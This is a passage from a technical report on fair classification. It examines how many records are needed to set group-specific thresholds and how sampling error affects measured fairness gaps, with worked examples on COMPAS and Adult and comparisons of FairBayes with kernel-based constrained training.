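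The first term also assumes that the analyst knows only how smooth the probabilities are. With β = γ = 1, halving this term takes 4 times as many records with two features, 16 times as many with six, and 64 times as many with ten. A logistic regression avoids this increase if its form is correct. Its typical error is proportional to √(d/n), where d is now the number of parameters. With γ = 1, the loss of accuracy is therefore proportional to d/n, so doubling the records halves it.

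With such a model, the errors from the scores and the thresholds shrink at the same rate when γ is 1, and their relative size depends on the constants. In the example with 600 and 400 people, separate six-parameter models would add about 0.003 to the fairness-aware excess risk, compared with 0.0002 from the thresholds. Improving the scores would therefore reduce this risk more than improving the thresholds would, but the population gap would still depend mostly on the counts used to set the thresholds.

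### Records needed for a given gap or accuracy

The standard error of the gap leads to more useful sample sizes. Suppose the analyst chooses cut-offs that make the sample gap zero and wants the population gap to be within the tolerance in 95% of samples. With a positive rate r in both groups, demographic parity requires about

n = (1.96/δ)² × r(1 − r) × (1/p_1 + 1/p_0)

records. For equal opportunity, r is the true positive rate, and the share of the whole sample that belongs to each group and has label 1 replaces p_a. The table uses the rates from the earlier example, with 45% of each group predicted 1 for demographic parity and a true positive rate of 60% for equal opportunity. In the larger group 45% of people have label 1, and in the smaller group 40% do.

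| Measure | Group shares | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 60% and 40% | 9,900 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Demographic parity | 90% and 10% | 26,000 | 4,200 | 1,100 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% and 40% | 23,000 | 3,700 | 920 |
| Equal opportunity | 90% and 10% | 63,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |

These numbers cover only the records used to set the thresholds, and they hold only if the scores behave the same way on new people. The filtered COMPAS data contain 5,278 defendants, about 60% Black and 40% white. Using all of them to set the thresholds would be enough for a tolerance of 0.05 under either measure but not for 0.02. A 30% held-out sample would have just under 1,600 people, which is barely enough for demographic parity at 0.05 and less than half of what equal opportunity requires.

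The amount of data needed for accuracy depends more on the model. If each 0.01-wide band of probabilities near the cut-off contains 1% of a group, estimation error in a correctly specified logistic regression with d parameters lowers that group's accuracy by about 0.25d/n, where n is the number of people in the group. Keeping the loss below 0.1 percentage points takes about 1,500 people with six parameters and 5,000 with 20. For a loss of 0.5 points, about 300 people are enough with six parameters and 1,000 with 20. These figures assume a separate model for each group, and pooling data across groups can reduce them.

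### An explicit bound for the thresholds

Sharma and colleagues proved how many records are sufficient to estimate the cut-offs when the analyst has exact probabilities. Their result for demographic parity takes the shift t (λ in the paper) as fixed in advance. The estimated cut-off for group a is then within e of the correct one, with probability at least 1 − ε, if the number of records exceeds

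t² × log(4/ε) / (2e²·p_a⁴),

where log is the natural logarithm. The number must also exceed (2/p_a²) × log(4/ε) and 2/p_a, but both are much smaller in the cases below. With t = 0.06, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, about 3,100 records are sufficient for a group that makes up 40% of the population, and about 790,000 for one that makes up 10%.

These sample sizes are sufficient, but smaller ones will often do. With t fixed, the only unknown in the cut-off is the group's share, p_a. The usual normal approximation for a share gives about 320 and 31,000 records for the same accuracy and confidence.

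The difference comes from two steps in the formula's derivation. The first uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability that a sample average falls far from the true mean. The inequality applies to any bounded quantity, so it does not account for a share near 10% varying less than one near 50%. The second allows for an estimated share as low as half the true one, which doubles the effect that an error in the share has on the cut-off and quadruples the number of records required.

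Part of the increase from 3,100 to 790,000 comes from holding t constant. With t = 0.06, the cut-off moves from 0.50 to 0.425 for a group with a 40% share, but to 0.20 for a group with a 10% share. If the smaller group's cut-off also moved by only 0.075, t would be 0.015, and the bound would give about 49,000 records and the normal approximation about 1,900. Sharma and colleagues note that the number required may change drastically with the size of the correction and the group shares.

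An analyst who also has to estimate t may need more data than the bound indicates. In the example with 1,000 people, uncertainty about the group's share moves the smaller group's cut-off by about 0.003, while uncertainty about t moves it by 0.018. Estimating that cut-off to within 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 13,000 people, compared with the bound of 3,100 for a fixed t. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their algorithm, which chooses each value of t from the estimated gap. Their guarantees assume a fixed value, so they do not directly apply to the algorithm.

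For equal opportunity, the bound depends on the share of the population that belongs to the group and has label 1. If that share is 16%, as in the smaller group of the earlier example, about 51,000 records are enough with the same shift, error and confidence.

The paper also shows that 18 × log(6/ε)/e² records, besides those used for the cut-offs, are enough to estimate the classifier's error rate from exact probabilities. That is about 860,000 records for an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence. Counting mistakes in a labelled sample would give the same precision with at most about 9,600. The bound for the disparity itself also scales with 1/e², but the paper doesn't specify the constant. None of these bounds is a good basis for deciding that a dataset is too small.

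### Simulations with more data and smaller groups

Simulations include the errors in both the scores and the thresholds. Zeng and colleagues varied the sample size and group shares for FairBayes-DPP, their algorithm for predictive parity. They generated two features from normal distributions whose means depended on the person's group and label. In the sample-size experiment, group 1 made up 30% of the population, and 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 had label 1. They trained logistic regressions on 5,000 to 25,000 records, tested each classifier on another 5,000, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

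FairBayes-DPP had a smaller gap in positive predictive value than the unconstrained classifier, and its performance improved with more training data, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to lower estimation error. They present these results only in graphs, but their published conference paper includes a table for 50,000 training records from the same population. The average gap was 0.038 with FairBayes-DPP and 0.113 without it.

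Most of the 0.038 gap measured after training on 50,000 records probably comes from the test data, so it is weak evidence that large training samples leave substantial disparity. The same table includes a population in which 20% of both groups have label 1, so the most accurate classifier has no gap. The measured gap there was still 0.046 for the unconstrained classifier and 0.049 for FairBayes-DPP.

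The reason is that the rule predicts 1 for few people in the test set. In the population with a true gap of 0.113, the optimal fair rule predicts 1 for only about 2% of group 0, or about 75 of the group's 3,500 members in the test set, even though group 0 is the larger group. With so few people, the positive predictive value has a standard error of about 0.05, which alone would produce an average measured gap of about 0.04. Sampling error in the thresholds would raise this to roughly 0.06 with 5,000 training records and 0.045 with 25,000. More training data helps, but the size of the test set limits how much of the improvement is visible.

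The second experiment used 25,000 training records and varied the share of group 0. Zeng and colleagues give the range as 0.5 to 0.9, but they also call group 0 the minority and describe the results when its share is "very small", so either the range or the description is wrong. The experiment does not establish a minimum group size.

Zeng and colleagues report lower accuracy when group 0 was very small, which they attribute to unstable estimates of its probabilities. A simpler explanation is that group 0 is easier to classify, so overall accuracy falls as its share of the population shrinks. Even with exact probabilities, the best unconstrained classifier is right for about 81% of group 0 and 71% of group 1, because label 1 is uncommon in group 0. Estimation error in a small logistic regression would add little to this, because group 0 would still have 2,500 training records if its share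 were 10%.

FairBayes-DPP's results also became unstable when group 0 was very small, and sampling error explains this more convincingly. If group 0 made up 10% of the data, the optimal fair rule would predict 1 for about 50 of its members in the training data and 10 in the test data. The standard errors of the group's positive predictive value would be about 0.06 and 0.14, respectively, so the measured gap between groups would vary widely between repetitions even if the probabilities were exact.

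## Checking the remaining disparity on a small test set

After adjusting the thresholds, an analyst needs to check how large a gap remains among new people. This is also hard with a small dataset, because the test set is only part of it and the gap measured there has its own sampling error.

### The smallest gap a test can detect

A significance test at the usual 5% level rejects parity when the sample gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The power of the test is the probability that it rejects parity when there is a true gap of a given size. For 80% power, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. With n people in each group and rates near 0.5, the standard error is √(0.5/n), so detecting a gap g takes

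n = 2.8² × 0.5/g²

people per group. That is about 390 for a gap of 0.10, 1,570 for a gap of 0.05 and 9,800 for a gap of 0.02.

With 600 people in one group and 400 in the other, and the standard error of 0.032 from the earlier example, a significance test would detect a true gap of 0.05 only about one time in three. A sample gap has to exceed 0.063 to be significant, so a significant result would overstate the true gap. Equal opportunity compares only people with label 1, of whom there are 270 in one group and 160 in the other, so the true gap would have to be about 0.14 for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

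The choice of test also affects whether a disparity is detected. *FairTree* (2026) compares a fluctuation test with a permutation test for differences in a model's loss between groups, using simulated datasets of 500 people. The fluctuation test kept high power when the smaller group was only 20% of the sample, while the permutation test had low power at every group size.

Failing to find a gap does not show that the gap is small. To conclude that the gap is within a tolerance of 0.05, with a 5% risk of error, the analyst needs a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. Even if the true gap is zero, the analyst needs about 1,710 people per group to have an 80% chance of getting such an interval.

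### Why average absolute gaps never reach zero

Researchers often report the absolute gap averaged over several runs, so positive and negative sampling errors do not cancel. If the true gap is zero and the standard error is s, the average absolute gap is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. With a standard error of 0.032, a classifier with perfect parity would have an average absolute gap of about 0.026. A classifier with a true gap of 0.02 would average 0.030, which is hard to distinguish from 0.026. More runs make the average more precise but do not lower the 0.026 expected under perfect parity.

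The floor is much higher when the measure is the difference between the highest and lowest rates among several groups. The filtered COMPAS data contain only 11 Native American defendants, so a 30% test set would include about three. Even if the underlying rate of positive predictions were 0.45 in every group, the rate in a sample of three people would differ from 0.45 by nearly 0.25 on average.

Such measurement choices can affect whether threshold adjustment appears to work. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's threshold adjustment tool, ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations, including one on COMPAS with six racial groups. The demographic parity gap was above 0.2 before adjustment in 14 combinations of model and dataset. The tool reduced the gap in nine of these and appeared to fail in the other five. All five failures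 reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on held-out data.

### Estimates from 50 to 200 labels

Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, measured this sampling error on common fairness datasets. They drew 1,000 random samples of 50, 100 and 200 labelled people from the test data, calculated the gap in true positive rates in each sample, and compared it with the gap in the full test set. The comparisons included the gaps by race and by sex in COMPAS.

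Many of the estimates were at least two or three times the full-test gap, and a "relatively large percentage" had the wrong sign. Ji and colleagues do not give that percentage, but their other results allow a rough calculation. For a logistic regression on COMPAS with 200 labels, the estimated gap between the sexes was off by 10.0 percentage points on average, which implies a standard error of about 12.5 points. If the true gap were 5 points, about a third of samples with 200 labels would give an estimate with the wrong sign, as would about four in ten samples with 100 labels.

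They also simulated a population in which the smaller group makes up 20% of people, 20% of each group has label 1, and the two groups' true positive rates are 95% and 90%. Estimating this gap of 5 percentage points to within 1 point, with 95% probability, required at least 96,000 labelled people. Only 4% of them, about 3,800, belong to the smaller group and have label 1.

### Adding people without labels

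Ji and colleagues reduced the error by also using test records without labels. The method resembles the calculation of true positive rates from scores described earlier, but it first recalibrates the scores:

1. Use the labelled people to fit a correction with three parameters for each group, which converts the model's scores into calibrated probabilities. The groups' parameters come from a shared distribution, so a group with few labels borrows information from the others.
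2. Apply the correction to the unlabelled people. Someone with a calibrated probability of 0.8 and a prediction of 1, for example, counts as 0.8 of a correct prediction.
3. Combine these values with the observed outcomes of the labelled people and calculate the gap.
4. Repeat the calculation for many plausible values of the correction's parameters to get an interval for the gap.

The next table shows the average absolute error, in percentage points, for a logistic regression on COMPAS. The "Bayesian, labels only" column comes from a simpler method that starts from a flat prior for each group's rate.

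| Gap | Labels | Counting | Bayesian, labels only | With unlabelled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 100 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Accuracy, by race | 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 100 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| True positive rate, by race | 200 | – | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| True positive rate, by sex | 200 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 |

The dash means that counting gave no estimate in some samples, because one of the groups had nobody with label 1.

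Unlabelled data helped most when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels there was less room for improvement, and any remaining bias in the correction mattered more. For a random forest on Adult, the error in the accuracy gap between the sexes was 2.0 points with unlabelled data and 1.6 points from counting on the labelled data alone. The intervals had roughly the right coverage. With 100 labels and a neural network, the 95% intervals for the accuracy gap contained the full-test value in 92% to 99% of runs, depending on the dataset.

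These errors are smaller than an analyst should expect when estimating the gap in a wider population. Ji and colleagues treated the gap in the full test set as the truth and drew their unlabelled people from that same set. The COMPAS test set had 2,056 people, including roughly 140 women who reoffended. Its gap in true positive rates between men and women therefore estimates the gap among all defendants with a standard error of about 4.5 points, more than twice the 1.8-point error in the table.

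As when setting thresholds, an estimate that uses unlabelled people relies on the scores it is meant to check. The recalibration in step 1 guards against this only if its labels were not used to fit the scores or set the thresholds.

### Tests for large and small groups

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that changes with the size of the group. The test compares the group's positive prediction rate with that of everyone else. It starts by counting the positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group.

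If all four counts are at least 30, the analyst uses a Wald test, which divides the sample gap by its standard error. Otherwise, the analyst uses a Bayesian test with a flat prior, which in effect adds one person to each of the four counts. The analyst then draws many values of the gap from the posterior distribution and rejects parity if zero lies outside the middle 95% of them.

The second test is necessary because the usual standard error can be far too small in a tiny group. If a group has two members and the classifier predicts 0 for both, its sample rate is 0 and the formula r(1 − r)/n gives a variance of zero. A bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement to estimate sampling error, has the same flaw, since every resample of those two people also has a rate of 0. Ferrara and colleagues compared the 95% intervals for four groups in the Adult data:

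| Group | People | Wald | Bootstrap | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.178 to −0.118 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.130 to −0.098 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

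The choice of 30 as the minimum count is not critical. Across all groups and splits of the Adult data, the procedure found 1,159 violations with a minimum count of 1. It found 1,098 with a minimum of 10 and 1,097 with a minimum of either 20 or 30.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated when a group is too small for the test to detect any disadvantage. If half of all people get the unfavourable prediction, at least nine members of a group of ten must get it before the test rejects parity. If 90% of all people get it, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them get it.

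One study trained a classifier on 20 random splits of COMPAS and compared its test for disparity with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 0.1. For one small group, defined by a combination of protected attributes, the fixed rule found a violation in about half of the splits, while the test found none. For a larger group, the test found a violation in every split. On Adult, the test detected a gap below 0.1 in a large group, which the fixed rule missed.

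Consistent results in a small group are weak evidence that a test is reliable, because a test with little power also consistently fails to reject parity. As a group grows very large, the test will eventually reject parity over a gap too small to matter, so an analyst who has set a tolerance should compare the whole interval for the gap with that tolerance. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Race, age and sex and their combinations define up to 83 groups in the COMPAS data, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about four even if no gaps existed.

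### Estimating disparity in many small subgroups

In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, a preprint on the approach that O'Neill and Costello mention, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) reduced the error by estimating all the subgroups' rates together. The smallest group in the Adult data has 9,216 people when they are divided by sex, but only five when they are divided by sex, race and nationality.

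Foulds and colleagues recommend a hierarchical logistic regression. It predicts each subgroup's rate, in log-odds, from the separate effects of sex, race and any other protected attributes, then allows each subgroup to deviate from that prediction. The model also estimates the typical size of these deviations and gives a subgroup's own data more weight when the subgroup is larger.

Disparity here is the largest difference in log rates between any two subgroups. On this scale, the "80% rule" that US regulators use as evidence of discrimination corresponds to 0.223. With 1% of the COMPAS data (about 72 people), the average difference from the full-data value was 0.541 for estimates from simple counts, 0.393 for the hierarchical model, and 0.208 for a Bayesian logistic regression without subgroup deviations. With 1% of the Adult data, the hierarchical model did best, with an error of 0.341 compared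 with 2.105 for simple counts.

All the COMPAS errors are close to or above the legal benchmark, so 72 people are too few to show whether a classifier meets it, even with the better models. Pulling estimates for small subgroups towards the common pattern can also hide a disparity that affects only one subgroup, such as young Black women.

### Variation between splits

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, examined how results change with how the data are split into training and test sets. They ran each method on the same ten random splits of five datasets, including the COMPAS data for all reoffending and for violent reoffending. Each split used two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing.

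Friedler and colleagues found that accuracy and disparity varied widely across random splits of the data, even for a single method, and that no method was best on both measures in every dataset. On Adult, one form of constrained training seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and disparity by sex, but its disparity varied so much that they considered it less attractive. They recommend reporting results over a moderate number of random splits. None of the fairness methods they tested adjusts thresholds after training, so the study provides only indirect evidence about threshold adjustment.

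*FairPrep* (2019) suggests that untuned models may explain much of this variation. In its experiments on the German Credit data, which has 1,000 people, tuning the models by cross-validation often raised accuracy and made disparity vary less over 16 random seeds. But tuning cannot remove the sampling error of the test set. Each test set had 200 people, about 60 of them women, which implies a standard error of about 0.07 for the demographic parity gap between the sexes.

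### What each source of variation measures

A standard deviation in a results table can describe three different things:

- **The people sampled.** This variation shows how the result would change with new people from the same population. An analyst can estimate it with a standard error or a bootstrap.
- **The split.** This variation shows how the result depends on which of the available people go into training and which into testing. It includes some of the sampling error, but every split reuses the same dataset.
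- **The random seed.** With the data and split fixed, this variation comes only from chance within the algorithm, as in the FairBayes results on Adult.

Narla got different results from otherwise identical runs of ThresholdOptimizer, even though the underlying models had fixed seeds. The tool chooses randomly between thresholds for some people when it makes predictions, and this step has a separate seed that Narla had not set. Setting it made the results reproducible but did not make them more certain as estimates for new people.

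Treating splits as independent samples makes results look too precise. Ferrara and colleagues trained a classifier that averaged 71.4% accuracy over 20 splits of COMPAS, with a standard deviation of 0.94 percentage points. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 0.21 points, but even a test on 7,214 independent people would have a standard error of about 0.53 points. A common correction multiplies the variance across splits by 1/20 plus the ratio of test to training people, instead of by 1/20 alone, which gives a standard error of 0.70 points here.

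The standard deviation of the gap across splits after threshold adjustment combines error in the thresholds with error in the test. Suppose an analyst sets thresholds for demographic parity on two thirds of the 5,278 Black and white defendants in the filtered COMPAS data and tests them on the rest. With a positive rate of 0.45, the thresholds leave a population gap with a standard deviation of 0.017, and the test adds a standard error of 0.024. The combined standard deviation is √(0.017² + 0.024²), or about 0.030.

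The analyst can estimate the real gap by reversing this calculation: subtracting the squared test error from the squared standard deviation across splits, then taking the square root, recovers 0.017. The average signed gap would be close to zero in this example. It can be used to detect a consistent bias towards one group, but not to measure the gap that a single classifier leaves.

### A procedure for small datasets

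An analyst can combine these checks as follows:

1. **Repeat the whole pipeline on new splits.** For each split, fill in missing values, scale the features, tune the model, fit the scores and set the thresholds again, without using the test people in any of these steps. Keep the proportions of each group and label the same across splits, and record the gap with its sign.

2. **Bootstrap within groups.** In each test set, draw as many people from each group as it contains, with replacement, and recalculate the gap with the classifier and cut-offs fixed. The middle 95% of about 2,000 such gaps gives an interval. For equal opportunity, resample the people with label 1 in each group. If any of the counts behind a rate is in single digits, use a Bayesian interval instead.

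3. **Report intervals for both the gap and accuracy.** The interval from one test set covers only the sampling of test people, so report the standard deviation across splits beside it. Averaging the intervals from many splits does not make them narrower, because the splits share people. With 1,000 test people and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 2.8 points either side.

4. **Compare methods on the same splits and the same bootstrap samples.** *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of constrained training methods, attributes diverging results in earlier work to inconsistent data preparation and splits. Using the same people also makes the comparison more precise. If two methods are each about 70% accurate on separate test sets of 1,000 people, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 2.0 points. If they share a test set and disagree about only 80 people, it is about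 0.9 points.

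## What the COMPAS experiments show, and when to train with a constraint instead

Zeng and colleagues compared FairBayes with several other methods on three datasets. It did slightly worse than a competitor only on COMPAS, where a form of constrained training (building the fairness requirement into model fitting) gave the best results. They suggested that COMPAS is too small for good estimates of η_a(x), which is plausible, but their experiments did not test this. If they are right, an analyst with few records might do better to train with a constraint.

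### FairBayes on COMPAS

Zeng and colleagues predicted reoffending with a two-layer neural network with 32 hidden neurons. Their data preparation follows *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation* (Cho, Hwang and Suh, 2020), which uses 3,536 COMPAS records for training and 1,742 for testing. They set aside a fifth of the training records for validation, leaving about 2,830 for training.

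The total of 5,278 is the number of Black and white defendants in the filtered COMPAS data. The "non-white" group in these experiments is therefore probably just the 3,175 Black defendants, not all 4,069 non-white defendants.

The table compares FairBayes at a tolerance of zero with Cho and colleagues' kernel-based training, averaged over 20 runs.

| Dataset (training records) | Measure | FairBayes: accuracy | FairBayes: gap | Kernel-based: accuracy | Kernel-based: gap |
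|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (3,536) | Demographic parity | 0.651 | 0.007 | 0.647 | 0.006 |
| COMPAS (3,536) | Equal opportunity | 0.647 | 0.029 | 0.643 | 0.023 |
| Adult (32,561) | Demographic parity | 0.832 | 0.003 | 0.840 | 0.054 |
| Adult (32,561) | Equal opportunity | 0.849 | 0.010 | 0.838 | 0.032 |
| Law School (77,267) | Demographic parity | 0.787 | 0.001 | 0.788 | 0.021 |
| Law School (77,267) | Equal opportunity | 0.788 | 0.011 | 0.788 | 0.028 |

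FairBayes had the smallest gaps of all the methods on Adult and Law School, while kernel-based training had the smallest on COMPAS. The other constrained methods did worse on COMPAS. Adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, had an accuracy of 0.593 and a demographic parity gap of 0.14. Two methods that adapt the training to each group were more accurate (0.663 and 0.672) but left gaps of more than 0.20.

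In the COMPAS rows, FairBayes was 0.4 percentage points more accurate on both measures, and its gaps were only 0.1 and 0.6 points larger, so these rows do not show that it did worse overall. Zeng and colleagues judged it "slightly inferior" from graphs of accuracy against disparity over many settings.

The contrast between datasets also depends on how kernel-based training was configured. Instead of a tolerance, it has a weight λ that sets how strongly it penalises the gap, and the table uses λ = 0.75 throughout. That weight nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap on COMPAS but left a gap of 0.054 on Adult, so the two methods were not set to reach the same disparity. The graphs give a fairer comparison because they vary λ from 0.05 to 0.95, and FairBayes still does better on Adult.

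### Testing the small-data explanation

Zeng and colleagues did not vary the sample size on any real dataset, which they would have had to do, with everything else held the same, to show that it matters. For example, they could have trained both methods on random subsets of 3,000 Adult records and checked whether kernel-based training overtook FairBayes. COMPAS differs from Adult in more than size. Reoffending is harder to predict than income, and the COMPAS features take few distinct values, so many people share a score.

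The differences are also too small to rank the methods. An advantage of 0.4 points amounts to seven people in a test set of 1,742. If the two methods disagreed about a tenth of the test set, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.8 points.

The reported standard deviations, such as 0.004 for FairBayes's accuracy, do not include this error, because all 20 runs used the same data split and varied only the order of the batches, as in the Adult experiments. A COMPAS batch contained up to 2,048 records, most of the training data, so changing the order had little effect.

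The single split also makes the demographic parity gaps look smaller than an analyst should expect. With 2,830 records for setting the thresholds, 1,742 for testing and 45% of each group predicted 1, the earlier calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.031 for the measured gap from sampling alone. Over many splits, the gap's average absolute value would be about 0.025, and fewer than one split in five would give a gap of 0.007 or less. Kernel-based training had a similar gap on the same people, so both methods probably benefited from a lucky split.

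### New splits in the 2024 paper

The paper by Zeng and colleagues that replaced this work in 2024 used 50 random splits, each with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. It compares three ways of reaching the same fair Bayes-optimal classifier:

- FPIR, a new version of FairBayes, adjusts the thresholds after training.
- FCSC, a form of constrained training, changes the cost of mistakes in each group. If a group's cut-off should be 0.55, a false positive costs 0.55 and a false negative costs 0.45, so the model learns to predict 1 only when the probability exceeds 0.55.
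- FUDS changes the proportions of labels in the training data, which has the same effect as changing the costs.

The average demographic parity gaps on COMPAS were:

| Tolerance | Thresholds (FPIR) | Constrained training (FCSC) | Resampling (FUDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| 0.06 | 0.062 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| 0.12 | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.111 |
| 0.18 | 0.177 | 0.180 | 0.169 |
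| 0.24 | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.227 |

At zero tolerance, the gap on COMPAS after threshold adjustment is more than four times the 0.007 reported in 2022. Most of this gap is what sampling error would produce in a dataset this small, even if the scores were perfect. The same calculation predicts an average absolute gap of about 0.024 for a 70/30 split of 5,278 people. For Adult, which has about 45,000 people, a fifth of them predicted 1, it predicts 0.007, and the paper reports 0.006.

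The COMPAS results also show no benefit from avoiding exact probabilities. FCSC and FUDS never use a score as a probability, but at zero tolerance their gaps were at least as large as FPIR's. In a simulation with 10,000 training records and a correctly specified model, all three methods had the same average gap (0.013) and accuracy (0.722).

Kernel-based training was the best method on COMPAS in the 2022 experiments, but it did worse than FCSC on the same dataset in 2024. Zeng and colleagues report that its accuracy fell suddenly as the gap approached zero. This change is another reason not to rely on the 2022 ranking. Zeng and colleagues don't repeat the claim that COMPAS was too small in either the 2024 results or the closing discussion, where they leave the behaviour of these methods in finite samples to future work.

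### FairBayes-DPP on COMPAS

Zeng and colleagues also tested FairBayes-DPP on COMPAS. They repeated the experiment 100 times with new random samples and compared its gap in positive predictive value with that of an unconstrained network. FairBayes-DPP had a smaller average gap and almost the same accuracy. A paired t-test gave a p-value of 3.09 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.90 × 10⁻⁴ on Adult.

Each repetition used samples of 70% of the data for training, 50% for validation and 30% for testing, drawn with replacement. These shares add up to 150%, so the three sets must overlap unless the shares mean something else. If each set is an independent sample from the whole dataset, about half of the test records also appear in the training set, and about 70% appear in the training or validation set.

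This overlap favours FairBayes-DPP. It chooses thresholds that equalise the positive predictive values in the validation set, so a test set containing many of the same people will tend to show a small gap too. The unconstrained network uses the validation set only to select a model, so it benefits less.

The p-value also depends on the number of repetitions. A value of 3.09 × 10⁻⁸ over 100 repetitions means the average improvement was about 0.6 times its standard deviation, so FairBayes-DPP would have had the larger gap in roughly three repetitions out of ten. With 25 repetitions and the same average improvement, the p-value would have been about 0.004. The test treats the repetitions as independent, although they all reuse the same few thousand defendants.

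The experiment is therefore evidence that FairBayes-DPP reduced the gap within this dataset, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the method would reduce the gap for new defendants. Zeng and colleagues compared FairBayes-DPP only with unconstrained learning, so the experiment also provides no evidence about constrained training.

### How kernel-based training works

Neural networks learn by making many small changes to their parameters, each in the direction that reduces a loss. The demographic parity gap is hard to include in that loss because it depends on how many people score above the cut-off. A small parameter change usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the gap stays the same and can't be used to choose the direction of the next change.

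Cho and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth estimate. They treat each score as the centre of a narrow bell curve, called a kernel, and add up the part of each curve that lies above the cut-off. With cut-off τ and kernel width h, the estimated share of group a predicted 1 is

(1/n_a) Σ Q((τ − η̂_i)/h),

where the sum runs over the n_a people in the group, η̂_i is person i's score, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

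Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, h is 0.1 and three people have scores of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70. An ordinary count gives them values of 0, 1 and 1, so the share above the cut-off is 0.67. The kernel estimate gives them 0.31, 0.69 and 0.98, for a share of 0.66. The shares are nearly the same, but the kernel estimate responds to small changes in the scores. Raising the 0.55 score by 0.01 adds about 0.035 to that person's contribution, while the same increase to the 0.70 score adds only 0.005.

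The training loss combines the usual prediction loss with the size of the estimated gap, weighted by λ. Training lowers scores in the group with the higher share above the cut-off and raises them in the other, mainly for people close to the cut-off. For equalised odds, the method makes a separate estimate for each combination of group and label. The absolute value of the gap has no defined slope at zero, so Cho and colleagues replaced it with the Huber loss, which is smooth there.

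Kernel estimates of a whole distribution often need very large samples when there are many features. Cho and colleagues point out that their method avoids this problem because it applies the kernel only to the score, a single number. The kernel's width also matters little. In their test with 10,000 values, where half should lie above the cut-off, widths of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave estimates of 0.506, 0.508 and 0.509 for that share.

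However, smoothing does not remove sampling error. A simple count of 10,000 values has a standard error of 0.005, and all three estimates were between one and two standard errors too high. On COMPAS, a kernel-based model that equalises the groups in its training data will still leave some gap between the groups when applied to new people, as FairBayes does.

### Whether constrained training needs less exact probabilities

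FairBayes needs scores on the same probability scale in both groups. Kernel-based training keeps a common cut-off and moves the scores, so the scores can be far from the true probabilities as long as they put each person on the correct side of the cut-off.

This advantage is probably small when the errors preserve the ranking. In the earlier example, scores that were 0.05 too low for everyone in one group added less than one mistake per 1,000 people after FairBayes reset the thresholds. A poor ranking adds more mistakes, but constrained training has to learn the ranking from the same records.

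Constrained training could have a larger advantage if it reduced overfitting. A penalty on the gap rules out some patterns that a flexible network might otherwise learn from noise. But a flexible network can also achieve a small gap on its training data and still have a larger one on new people. Correcting that requires retraining with a different λ, whereas threshold adjustment can use held-out scores to reset the cut-offs directly.

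Retraining also makes it slower to check results over many splits. In Zeng and colleagues' COMPAS experiments, FairBayes took 16 seconds for 50 tolerances, while the kernel-based method took 243 seconds for ten values of λ. Repeating these runs over 50 splits would take about 13 minutes and 3.4 hours, respectively. Computing time is rarely an obstacle with a few thousand records, but choosing λ on a small validation set adds another source of error.

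### When a restricted model makes thresholds inadequate

Threshold adjustment is optimal when the scores are the true probabilities, but it can do badly when the model is too simple to represent them. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) proved in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that correcting an unconstrained model after training can be far from optimal under equalised odds.

In a simple example, a model can use only one of two features. The larger group makes up 90% of the population, and half of each group has label 1. The first feature matches the label for 95% of the larger group but only 50% of the smaller group, where it is pure noise. The second matches the label for 90% of both groups. Unconstrained training selects the first feature because it matches the label for 90.5% of people overall, compared with 90% for the second.

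With the first feature, the smaller group's scores contain no information, so any cut-off gives that group equal true and false positive rates. Equalised odds requires the larger group to have the same two rates, which reduces accuracy to 50% in both groups. A model trained with the constraint would use the second feature and achieve 90% accuracy with no gap.

The problem disappears if each group has its own model, because the smaller group's model would then use the second feature. It also depends on the fairness measure. Under equal opportunity, threshold adjustment would keep its 90.5% accuracy by predicting 1 for a random 95% of the smaller group. This meets the requirement, but few analysts would want this result.

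Analysts with small samples tend to use simple, pooled models, which makes this problem more relevant. Woodworth and colleagues propose combining both approaches by training with an approximate constraint on half of the data, then correcting the predictions on the other half. They show that this procedure is nearly optimal statistically, but argue that the training problem is computationally intractable in general. Halving the data also adds substantial estimation error when the smaller group has only a few hundred people.

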